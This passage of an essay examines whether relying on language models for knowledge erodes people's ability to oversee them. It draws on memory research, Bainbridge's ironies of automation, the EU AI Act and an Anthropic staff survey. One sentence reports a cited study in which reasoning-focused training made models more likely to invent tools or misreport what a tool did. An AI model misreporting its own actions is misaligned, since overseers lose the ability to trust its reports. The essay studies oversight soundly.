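Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, watched teams at work rather than relying on people's accounts of themselves, as interviews and surveys do. They filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, as they diagnosed and treated a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that automatically adjusts a patient's breathing support. Staff consulted it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns in the data, and all had used it for at least six months.

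The researchers coded 9,850 events and looked at what came immediately after each one. They reported the results as z-scores, which measure how far a sequence departs from chance, and counted scores above 1.96 or below -1.96 as significant.

| What the team did, and what followed at once | Better-performing teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then proposed a new diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
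| Consulted the ventilator, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed a new diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Better teams were more likely than weaker ones to voice a doubt after consulting the ventilator, though they didn't consult it more often. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when they can point to a machine, because they risk less embarrassment. If so, having a machine on the team could help people speak up about errors, including those of senior staff.

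The study can't establish this, because nobody assigned teams to use the ventilator more or less. Perhaps skilled clinicians both get more information from a screen and perform better. For new diagnoses, the gap between 3.01 and 1.55 could easily be due to chance, although the gap for voicing doubts is harder to attribute to chance. The negative scores may partly reflect the order of conversation, since a question to a colleague usually leads to an answer before it leads to a new idea. Another limitation is that a ventilator supplies measurements the team must interpret, while a language model typically supplies the interpretation as well.

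In *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) propose that people include an agent in their transactive memory when it has enough mastery for the complexity of the task, and otherwise use it as external memory. They developed the theory from a case study of two health-coaching chatbots. One, MAX, coached children aged 10 to 15 with asthma and connected them with their families and health professionals. MAX recorded which relative was helping the child and texted that person when there was something to do, which is a simple form of allocation. It handled 99.5 percent of the 15,152 conversational turns with patients, and the professionals handled the other 74.

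MAX had a narrow role. Its teaching material came from a validated asthma comic, and doctors approved the content before any child saw it. Machine learning handled tasks such as recognising coughs at night or choosing a good moment for a message. The case shows that families and clinicians can work with a machine whose knowledge someone has checked in advance. A general language model, by contrast, will answer almost any question, and its reliability varies from question to question.

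The theory is hard to apply to such a model. By its test, the model might be a partner for the dose of a common antibiotic but only an external store for that of a rare drug in a small child. The pharmacist would have to know which case applied, but both answers sound equally confident. It is also unclear whose estimate of mastery counts. If it is the users' own, a fluent but inaccurate model could become a full member of the team's memory.

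### Could a model be part of someone's mind?

Some philosophers would say that a device a person relies on closely enough is part of that person's own mind rather than a partner. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued this in 1998 with the example of Otto and Inga, who both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a failing memory and looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. As *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains, Clark and Chalmers hold that both of them believe the museum is on 53rd Street even before Otto opens the notebook.

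Their reason is the parity principle, which *Situated Psychology* quotes in full. If something in the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it went on in the head, then it is part of that person's thinking. To keep every library and telephone directory from qualifying, Clark and Chalmers listed features that make the notebook special:

- Otto always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
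- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They were unsure whether the last condition is necessary, and later summaries often drop it. *Enacting Media*, for instance, mentions only reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. The condition matters a great deal for language models. A model on a phone can easily be constant and accessible, but if it generates a dose that the pharmacist has never seen, the pharmacist can't have accepted that dose earlier. If the condition is necessary, carrying the model doesn't amount to knowing the dosing rules. A saved copy of a protocol that the pharmacist once approved comes closer to Otto's notebook, if the model reproduces it faithfully.

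Automatic acceptance is a different problem because it conflicts with checking. By this test, the model stays outside a pharmacist's mind as long as they verify every dose. If they stop verifying, it becomes more a part of their mind without becoming any more accurate. So a person has no reason to believe a model's output just because the model has become part of how they think. If we accept the extended mind, the duty to check applies mainly to the decision to rely on a resource, which should be reviewed from time to time. The pharmacist also becomes more answerable for errors, since a wrong dose from the model would be like one they had misremembered.

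Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to generative AI, arguing that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources, and that this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. In a passage quoted in You On AI Encyclopedia's *Extended Cognitive Hygiene*, Clark writes that "we need to become better estimators of what to trust and when". He does not recommend trusting AI the way Otto trusts his notebook. Estimating what to trust demands more of users than choosing a good notebook, because they have to keep doing it as their questions change.

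Huebner accepts that some couples remember as a unit, but he denies that using the Internet extends anyone's mind. He argues that treating web pages as stored memories assumes that human memory is an archive of finished records. Psychologists have largely abandoned that view. The psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that "out of a few stored bone chips, we remember a dinosaur", meaning that people store a sketch of an event and fill in the rest from general knowledge.

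Some couples fill in gaps in their memories together. One partner's remark about their first date prompts the other to add something, which prompts the first again, and they may recover details that neither could recall alone. Huebner counts such a couple as one memory system because they do the work of remembering together. In a web search, information flows in one direction and the person only uses it. Huebner applies the same test to people, so a partner who only triggers someone else's memory is just a resource. By this standard, a specialist who reads out a dose over the telephone isn't part of a shared memory either.

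Huebner wrote before chatbots based on language models were in common use, but he said that to be a partner in transactive memory, a phone would have to exchange cues with its owner and help build a shared picture of a world they had inhabited together. Current models come closer to this than search engines did. They compose answers instead of retrieving finished records, they respond to corrections, and with saved chats they can help a clinician reconstruct why they halved a patient's dose last month. But a model was not present on the ward, and it has only the information about the patient that someone typed in or connected to it.

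Composing an answer, like recalling a conversation, can also produce the right theme with the wrong details, and a dosing decision depends on the details. Neisser compared the Watergate testimony of John Dean, a former White House lawyer, with the record and found that Dean was often right about the theme of the conversations but wrong about particular events. There is also a social risk. According to research that Huebner cites, when one partner speaks as the authority, the couple stop building a memory together and one person delivers a monologue. Much the same happens when a pharmacist accepts whatever the model writes.

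If Huebner is right, the user remains responsible for checking every answer. Dean used newspaper clippings to jog his memory, and Huebner treats them as input to remembering that happened entirely in Dean's head. A model's answer can work like a clipping for a pharmacist who has half forgotten the dosing rules, by reminding them of knowledge they can check the answer against. A pharmacist who never learned the rules must either trust the answer, as people trust an expert's word, or look up the dose elsewhere.

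## The argument that delegated recall undermines oversight

A pharmacist who looks up every dose elsewhere gains little by asking the model, so many will look up only the answers that seem wrong. They will then miss any wrong answer that seems right. The argument against delegated recall is that people miss more of these errors as they come to rely on the model, because they lose the knowledge they need to notice them.

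### What effective oversight is

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what it does or what follows from it. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk. On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things:

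- Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The pharmacist has it if they can change a dose before the drug reaches the patient.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The pharmacist has to see that the fourth dose is too high.
- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through, which is harder at the end of a double shift.
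- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A pharmacist who mainly wants to clear the queue falls short here.

These conditions can all be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Overseers can lack a good deal of knowledge as long as they know what the job requires. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it affects oversight through the other conditions, but they doubt that an incompetent overseer could be effective. For example, doctors with long experience of a disease will be better at recognizing when a system has misdiagnosed it.

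They also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. This is awkward for a hospital that names a pharmacist as its safeguard against the model's mistakes. If the pharmacist no longer knows enough to spot a mistake, on this account they aren't responsible for missing it, although they may be to blame for letting their knowledge lapse.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. In the least demanding case, a person takes over when the system fails. Detecting errors is harder. The hardest task is to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones well enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone. A pharmacist who distrusted the model and changed all four doses would correct the one that was wrong but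 spoil the three that were right.

Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A pharmacist who has forgotten the dosing rules can read the doubled dose but fails to interpret it as too high. The pharmacist misses the omitted fifth drug at the earlier step of noticing, because finding it requires going back to the twelve names and already knowing that this one matters.

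Together, the two accounts define oversight of a model as effective when the person checking can notice that an output is wrong, and can and does act on it, often enough to reduce harm.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists five abilities that a provider must give the people overseeing its system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues match these abilities to their own conditions as follows.

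| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
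| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Causal power and self-control |

Most of the knowledge in this list is about the system, not the subject it is working on. A pharmacist could know that models do badly on rare drugs, be on guard against automation bias, be free to reject the answer, and still approve the doubled dose. Correct interpretation might include knowledge of drugs, but this isn't explicit in the article. It mentions competence only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. However, Sterz and colleagues note that Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to provide competent and trained overseers.

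Warning people about automation bias may not achieve much either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new *Article 113*, the oversight rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Whether a general chatbot counts as high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for, so the pharmacist's model may never fall under Article 14.

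### The argument in steps

The case against delegated recall can be put like this:

1. People who get knowledge from a model cease to hold some of it, or never acquire it.
2. Catching the model's errors takes some of that same knowledge.
3. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

Therefore, relying on a model for knowledge weakens a person's oversight of it.

The words "that same" in the second step carry most of the weight. Write *L* for the knowledge that someone loses or never gains by relying on the model, and *C* for the knowledge that checking takes. The argument needs the two to overlap:

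$$L \cap C \neq \varnothing$$

The argument has to show that the knowledge people forget when they use a model is the same knowledge they need to check it. To catch the doubled dose, the pharmacist needs a rough idea of the usual range. To catch the omission, they need to know which drugs the kidneys clear, which they could know without remembering any doses. Finding Claude's arithmetic slip over meropenem takes neither kind of knowledge. Someone who has forgotten every dose but still knows which drugs the kidneys clear would miss the doubled dose and catch the other two mistakes.

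The third step is stronger than it needs to be, because oversight weakens even if the substitutes make up for part of the loss. An open handbook fully replaces a remembered dose, but the pharmacist needs a reason to open it. The conclusion is also comparative, meaning that this pharmacist catches fewer errors than they would have if they had kept the knowledge, though they may still catch many.

An obvious objection is that pharmacists have used handbooks for generations, apparently without losing their judgement. They surely forgot doses or never learned them, so the first step of the argument applies to books as well as models. But editors check a handbook's tables before printing, and because every reader sees the same figure, one who spots a mistake can get it corrected for all of them. A handbook's reader therefore seldom has to catch errors, whereas nobody has checked a model's answer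 before the pharmacist reads it.

The model takes the whole list and does the selecting, while a handbook leaves more of the work to the pharmacist. The pharmacist has to go through the twelve drugs and think of the kidneys for each one, which maintains the knowledge needed to notice an omission.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) considers a similar objection, that people learned to trust search engines to the right degree. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. That is a good answer for agents, but it doesn't settle the question for a chatbot whose reply the pharmacist can read at leisure. The objection does show that forgetting is harmless when the source is dependable and someone else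 has checked it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control, but human operators still had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it wasn't working. Her central irony was that more might depend on the operator as the control system became more advanced.

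An operator must understand the process to deal with an unusual fault, and Bainbridge argued that automation can erode that understanding in two ways. First, knowledge is harder to retrieve from long-term memory when it is rarely used, and her example was a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has ignored since. Second, operators develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Those who learned it in a classroom, without practice, would probably neither understand much of it nor remember it.

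The argument's first step is that people forget what they once knew or never learn it at all, and Bainbridge expected the second problem to show up later. Former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of her day, and she reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, the first years of any automation will look safer than they are. We could learn little about a hospital whose pharmacists have never worked without language models by studying one whose pharmacists all trained before those models existed.

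Bainbridge was just as doubtful that operators could monitor the computer, which she called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more into account, the person can't follow them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

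Giving the operator a nominal task didn't solve the problem, since people can log figures without noticing what they are. She also wondered whether a very clear display might do harm, because people remember material better when they have had to work out its meaning. An operator who takes in the information without effort may learn little about the plant. The same worry applies to a fluent list of doses with a reason for each.

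Some of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to the pharmacy. Operators had to take over within minutes or seconds, needed manual skill, and had to keep the current state of the plant in mind. A pharmacist can usually stop and look something up, and Bainbridge thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. She also thought that people can't keep watching a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. This is a limit on attention, so even an operator who had forgotten nothing would fail.

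About three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the question with case studies. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Because the paper relied on published cases, it was hard to tell how widespread the ironies were.

### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used it in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and one estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70 percent of the job. These employees check a model's output as part of their work, in a field they know well.

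Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. Some engineers had noticed this loss in themselves. One used to try every setting of a new tool and could then recall the details immediately when talking to teammates, but now had to ask the AI. Another explained that debugging by hand involves reading a lot of documents and code that don't help with the problem but gradually teach the engineer how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so much of that learning no longer happens.

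One engineer worried less about being able to work unaided than about being able "to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". For example, a security engineer needed experience to see that a solution Claude had proposed was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. They had learned to recognize good answers by programming "the hard way", and thought that someone starting out now would need deliberate effort to learn the same skill.

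Others rejected the worry. One said that the AI still made them think problems through and that being able to test ideas quickly had sped up their learning in some areas, which denies the first step of the argument. Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. That engineer accepts the first step but denies that the important knowledge was lost. A third admitted to losing skills as a software engineer but said "I just don't need them anymore", adding that the skills could come back if necessary. A fourth thought that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will someday return to how it was, which they didn't expect.

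The history of programming gives the last two some support. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and later languages did it for them. One engineer was glad to have learned how to do this but no longer much cared about doing it. Another pointed out that most engineers lost their deep understanding of how memory works as a result. That loss was usually acceptable, since the software that translates a programming language into machine instructions is so dependable that hardly anyone checks its output. If models became that dependable, engineers could let the old skills go.

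Until then, an engineer who says "I don't need them" is treating writing code and judging it as the same skill. An engineer may never have to write a certain kind of program again but still need to notice when Claude has written one badly. Being able to recover the skills later doesn't help much, because a reviewer needs them when flawed code appears, and without them can't tell that it is flawed.

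The study also bears on the argument's third step, because colleagues might help make up for what a person has lost. Staff had come to ask Claude first about things they used to ask each other. One employee sent it 80 to 90 percent of their questions, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, though the junior staff got their answers more effectively and learned faster. But about half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. People who do stop asking colleagues also stop learning who knows what, and may not know whom to ask when the model's answer looks odd.

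This evidence is thin. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, their answers weren't anonymous, and the company didn't report how many took each side. Nobody tested whether the heavier users of Claude had got worse at finding mistakes. The interviews are more useful for separating the claims in the argument, since engineers at one company, using one model, disagreed about every one of them.

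### When the model also acts

Gaube and colleagues call it a "central dilemma" that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current ways of building and using agents make this worse.

An agent might edit files, run commands and call other programs, asking the user for permission as it goes. The user is therefore the safeguard while also trying to get a job done. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

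Mitchell and colleagues mix two separate problems. People may approve requests without reading them, which is a failure of attention that rest might cure, or they may lose the knowledge they need to understand the requests, which rest won't restore. The argument about delegated recall concerns only the loss of knowledge, but much of what they describe is inattention. Their slogan is also too broad, because a pharmacist who works out each dose before looking at the model's answer is overseeing the model and getting practice at the same time. The damage comes from letting the model do the work and then checking it lightly or not at all.

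Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, though they don't document a case of it. If overseers approve confident plans they haven't understood, post-training may reward the model for producing more of them, which would make errors harder to see. Some users' loss of knowledge could then make the model worse for everyone, including those who kept theirs.

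The natural reply is that better models need less supervision. If a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a pharmacist catches 8 of them, 2 wrong answers reach patients. If a better model gets only 2 in 100 wrong and the pharmacist catches neither, 2 still reach patients. So even if delegated recall does weaken oversight, patients may be no worse off, and with a still better model they would gain.

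But only people who can tell right doses from wrong ones can confirm that the error rate has fallen to 2 in 100 for the kind of question the pharmacist is asking. Improvement can be uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which efforts to improve models' reasoning increased their tendency to make up tools or misreport what a tool had done. Users' approval is also a poor guide to progress, since people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Bainbridge concluded from the same difficulty that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators, who get so little experience on the job.

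Another response is to change what overseers do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that approving an agent's actions one by one defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern comes too late to prevent some harms. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would set out beforehand what the agent may do, which values it should respect and when it must stop and ask her. She would also step in when something goes wrong, and would later inspect the agent's records and revise the rules.

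A senior pharmacist might have the model refer every dose of certain drugs to a person whenever a patient's kidneys are weak. The duty pharmacist would then need to remember less, but the senior pharmacist would have to know which drugs belong on the list, and whoever read the records would have to recognise a bad dose. The pharmacy would need fewer people with this knowledge and would depend more heavily on each of them. If they all learned it before the pharmacy started using the model, the pharmacy is in the same position as Bainbridge's plants.

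## What people remember when they expect an external store

The argument against relying on a model for knowledge begins with the claim that people forget some of what it tells them or never learn it. Psychologists were testing a simpler version of this claim long before chatbots. They gave people something to remember, let some of them believe they could look it up later, and then tested everyone's memory without letting anyone look it up.

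### The Google effect

Wegner later asked whether people treat computers as partners in transactive memory. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported four experiments on this question in *Google Effects on Memory*.

In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key for the colour, while holding a six-digit number in mind. A word already on someone's mind distracts them from its colour, so they respond more slowly. After hard questions, students took 712 milliseconds on average to respond to words such as "Google" and "browser", and 591 for unrelated words such as "piano". The gap was smaller after easy questions. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people who don't know an answer start thinking about the Internet.

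In the second experiment, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain". Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The experimenters told half of each group to remember the statements. Participants who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more of them. The instruction to remember made no reliable difference.

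In the third experiment, participants saw a message after each statement that the computer had erased it, saved it, or saved it in a named folder. They then read statements, some slightly altered, and judged whether each was exactly what they had seen. They judged 93 percent of the erased statements correctly, compared with 88 percent of the saved ones and 85 percent of those saved in a named folder.

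In the fourth experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with bland names such as "Facts". Participants recalled 23 percent of the statements but could name the right folder for 49 percent. In Wegner's terms, they remembered the location better than the item. But the comparison favored the folders, because participants had to recall the statements with no help, whereas the question about the folder reminded them of the statement, and a guess would be right one time in six.

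### Which findings held up

Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. According to McGill University's *Digital amnesia has been exaggerated*, they got a similar result for 62 percent of the experiments, with effects about half the original size on average. They repeated only the first of Sparrow's experiments, with a final sample of 234 people, and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times, asked people to remember one number for a whole block of words instead of a new number for each word, and used computer terms that had become dated since she ran the experiment in 2006. Her team had not supplied its materials when Camerer and colleagues asked for them.

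Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, retested the first finding, taking account of these objections. He used current German words such as "WLAN" and "Spotify", showed each one once and gave a new number every time. After hard questions, people took 821 milliseconds to respond to Internet words and 825 to respond to the others. The data were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. However, reaction times varied a lot, and he analysed only the 89 of his 117 participants who were aged 44 or under, a restriction he had not planned. The sample sizes reported for the original experiment are also inconsistent, since its supplement gives 46 people while its main statistical test implies about 20 more. There is now little reason to believe that a hard question automatically brings the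 Internet to mind.

The second finding, on saved and erased statements, has held up better when repeated. Schooler and Storm, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, repeated it in 2021 with an extra step, which The Hechinger Report describes. Participants first took a practice quiz in which they could refer to trivia they had saved in a file. They later remembered fewer of the statements they had saved than of those they had deleted. But when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared. A second experiment found the effect again with trivia on ten topics. So people seem to stop trying to remember only once they have reason to rely on the store. A pharmacist who distrusts a model might likewise retain more of what it says, though nobody in these experiments used a model.

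*Internet use, users, and cognition* (Nagam, 2023) tested the second and fourth findings on middle-school pupils. Twenty pupils read 30 statements, half marked "Will Be Saved" and half "Will Be Erased". They recalled about 25 percent of the erased statements and 14 percent of the saved ones, whether or not they were told to remember them. These differences are significant only on one-tailed tests, so they add only a little support.

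To test the fourth finding, Nagam gave 22 pupils a cue for the statement as well as for the folder. The advantage for folders mostly disappeared, with pupils recalling 35 percent of folders and 31 percent of statements correctly. The order of the questions mattered much more. Pupils recalled about 45 percent of the statements when asked for the statement first, but 16 percent when asked for the folder first. The study is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the original result depended a good deal on how the experimenters asked the questions. None of these researchers repeated the third experiment.

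The British Psychological Society also objected that the 2011 experiments didn't involve the Internet. Writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. Later experiments with pen and paper support this.

### A meta-analysis of mixed studies

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants aged 12 to 89. It describes the overall effect as moderate and statistically significant, but gives the figure only in an online appendix. Individual effect sizes ranged from −0.85, an effect in the opposite direction, to 4.38, which is extremely large for psychology.

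The studies behind these widely differing results measured different things. Besides the experiments with saved and erased statements, Gong and Yang include studies of whether having a smartphone nearby interferes with working memory, and of whether people do better at reading exams on screen or on paper. Studies of how highly people rate their own thinking and memory had an average effect of 0.91, compared with 0.39 for the group that Gong and Yang label "behavioral phenotype", which includes Sparrow's work. The average across all these studies therefore doesn't estimate how much people forget when they expect to look something up.

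Some of the conclusions also go beyond the analysis. Gong and Yang write that people with a larger knowledge base are less susceptible, which would matter a lot for professionals, but their table of possible influences doesn't include knowledge. They describe North Americans as more susceptible based on a negative number (−1.04), although they had coded stronger effects as positive. They included only published studies, which tend to favour positive results, and checked for this bias by looking at the symmetry of a graph.

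### Losing a list

Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada have developed a simpler test, with much clearer results. In the version by Kelly and Risko (2021), in *Revisiting the influence of offloading memory on free recall*, 192 students went through these steps:

1. A screen shows 19 words, one at a time, for three seconds each. The student copies each word onto a sheet of paper.
2. The student puts the sheet in a folder and waits 15 seconds.
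3. The student takes the sheet out again and types as many of the words as possible.
4. After three rounds, the experimenters warn half the students that they won't have the sheet in the fourth round. The others expect to have it as before.
5. Everyone copies out a fourth list, and then has to recall it without the sheet.

Students learned to trust the sheet in the first three rounds, much as participants learned to trust the file in Schooler and Storm's practice quiz. In the fourth round, students who had expected to have the sheet recalled 30 percent of the words, or fewer than six, while those who knew they wouldn't have it recalled 54 percent, or about ten. Both groups saw the words for the same length of time and copied them all out, so the difference comes from what the students expected rather than from writing the words down.

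Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of scores within a group:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means the average person in the better group scores higher than about 79 percent of the other group. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025), in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, report that the loss in list experiments is often 0.8 or more. In the experiment with 192 students, it works out to about 1.4.

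People put less effort into learning words they expect to have in front of them, which partly explains why they remember fewer of them. Kelly and Risko have also told participants to expect only the beginning of each word at the test. These participants seemed to study as hard as people who expected no help, but remembered less when the beginnings didn't appear. Nobody has fully explained the part of the loss that isn't due to reduced effort.

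The loss also appeared uneven. For half the students, the tenth word on each list was red and in larger type. Students who had expected the sheet recalled this word about 71 percent of the time, against 77 percent for those who had not. When the tenth word was plain, the figures were roughly 27 and 49 percent. The experiment was too small to establish that recall fell less for the red word, but students who expected the sheet clearly still noticed and remembered what stood out.

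### Recognising what was on the list

In all of these tests, people had to produce the words themselves. Someone checking a model's answer can see the words on the screen, so poorer recall matters less if they can still recognize what they learned.

Kelly and colleagues ran five experiments in which people copied out 30 words, then saw them mixed with 30 new ones and had to say which were old. Each person lost access to the list twice, once with a warning and once without. The effect was largest in the final experiment, where people recognised 75 percent of the old words when they had expected to have the list and 81 percent when they had not. They wrongly accepted 16 and 15 percent of the new words, respectively. In the other four experiments, people recognised only two to four percentage points fewer old words when they had expected to have the list.

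Across the five experiments, the pooled d for telling old words from new was 0.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.38. This isn't strictly comparable with the 1.4 for recall, because here the researchers compared each person with themselves and divided the average difference by the spread of those differences. But a loss of two to six points is much smaller than one of 24.

Recognition may hold up well partly because people who expect an easy test hardly use the list. In the first experiment, people with the list beside them recognised only about 85 percent of the old words, though looking up every word would have given them 100 percent. Of those expecting to have the list, 72 percent said they had planned to rely mostly or entirely on their own memory. When Kelly and Risko asked the same question after a recall test, 77 percent said they had planned to rely mostly or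 entirely on the list. Kelly and colleagues leave open whether the drop in recognition would stay small if people relied on the list as heavily as they do for recall.

In the final experiment, people could study each word for as long as they liked. They spent 3.0 seconds on a word when they expected to have the list and 3.3 seconds when they didn't. The difference in study time accounted for less than a quarter of the drop in their ability to tell old words from new ones.

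Three of the experiments also asked people whether they remembered seeing a word, with some detail of the moment, or just knew it had been there. In the two larger ones, expecting to have the list reduced the share of studied words that people remembered in detail, but not their sense of familiarity with the rest. The two effects didn't differ reliably from each other, so the evidence that familiarity is unaffected is weak. If it is unaffected, people who lose a list may feel that a word was on it but remember little that would confirm it.

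Kelly and colleagues write that losing the list also made people more willing to say "old", but by their own formula the scores mean people became less willing. The percentages also fit a decrease, since people accepted fewer of the old words and hardly any more of the new ones. They seem to have become more hesitant about words they had seen.

These tests are easy in one important respect, because the new words were unrelated to the old ones. Nobody had to tell a right entry from a nearly right one, as a pharmacist must when a dose is double what it should be. Sparrow's third experiment came closer to this by using slightly altered statements, and saving impaired memory only modestly there too. Other researchers have tested checking more directly by secretly altering people's lists to see whether they notice.

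### Gist and false memories

People who expect to have a list later may forget some of its details but remember the gist. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2021) tested this in six experiments in *The gist of it*. Some participants copied out lists with a theme, such as "nurse", "patient" and "medicine". Others got the same words shuffled across lists, so no list had a theme. People normally recall themed lists better, because the theme reminds them of the words. If expecting to have the list stopped people from taking in the gist, this advantage should shrink.

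It didn't shrink in any of the six experiments. The last experiment, with 164 people, had the cleanest design because each person studied one list at a time and waited more than three minutes before the test.

| What people wrote down | Expected to have the list | Knew they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Words from shuffled lists | 23% | 52% |
| Words from themed lists | 41% | 63% |
| A related word that was never on the list | 44% | 20% |

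The theme raised recall by 18 points among people who had expected to have the list and by 11 points among those who had not. In some of the earlier experiments, it gave no advantage to people who knew they would have to rely on memory, even though the advantage of themed lists is one of the more reliable findings in memory research. Lu and colleagues partly attribute this to the order in which people recalled the words. It is therefore safer to conclude that a theme still helps people who expect to have the list than that it helps them more than it helps others.

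The last row of the table shows how remembering the gist without the details can lead to false recall. Each themed list left out one obvious word, such as "doctor" from the list about nurses and patients. People who expected to have the list wrote down the missing word 44 percent of the time, slightly more often than they recalled a word that had been on it. *Cognitive offloading increases false recall* (Lu, Kelly and Risko, 2020) had already reported this pattern in three experiments. In the 2021 series, false recall clearly rose in the three experiments in which people studied one list at a time. In the other three, people studied two mixed lists and expected to keep only one, and the rise was too small to tell from chance. Expecting to have the list did not reduce false recall in any of the six experiments.

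Before the last recall test, people correctly predicted that they would do worse on the list they had expected to be able to consult. They still overestimated their recall of that list, and they underestimated their recall of the list they had known they would have to remember. The overestimate disappeared when Lu and colleagues removed 17 people with extreme predictions, some of whom had probably misunderstood the instructions. On Kelly's recognition test, predictions barely differed between the two conditions, at 50 and 52 percent. Both were about chance level, while people actually got around 80 percent right.

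### Intending to remember

In the list experiments, one group used an external store and still learned. These students copied out every word, like everyone else, but knew they wouldn't have the sheet during the test. They recalled 54 percent of the words. In Dupre and Ball's terms, they were making a duplicate, while the students who expected to have the sheet were substituting it for memory.

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) examines the role of intention more directly, in three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied patterns and could keep looking back at the original or hold more of it in mind. When the researchers made looking back harder, participants did it less and copied worse, but they remembered the patterns better on a surprise test afterwards.

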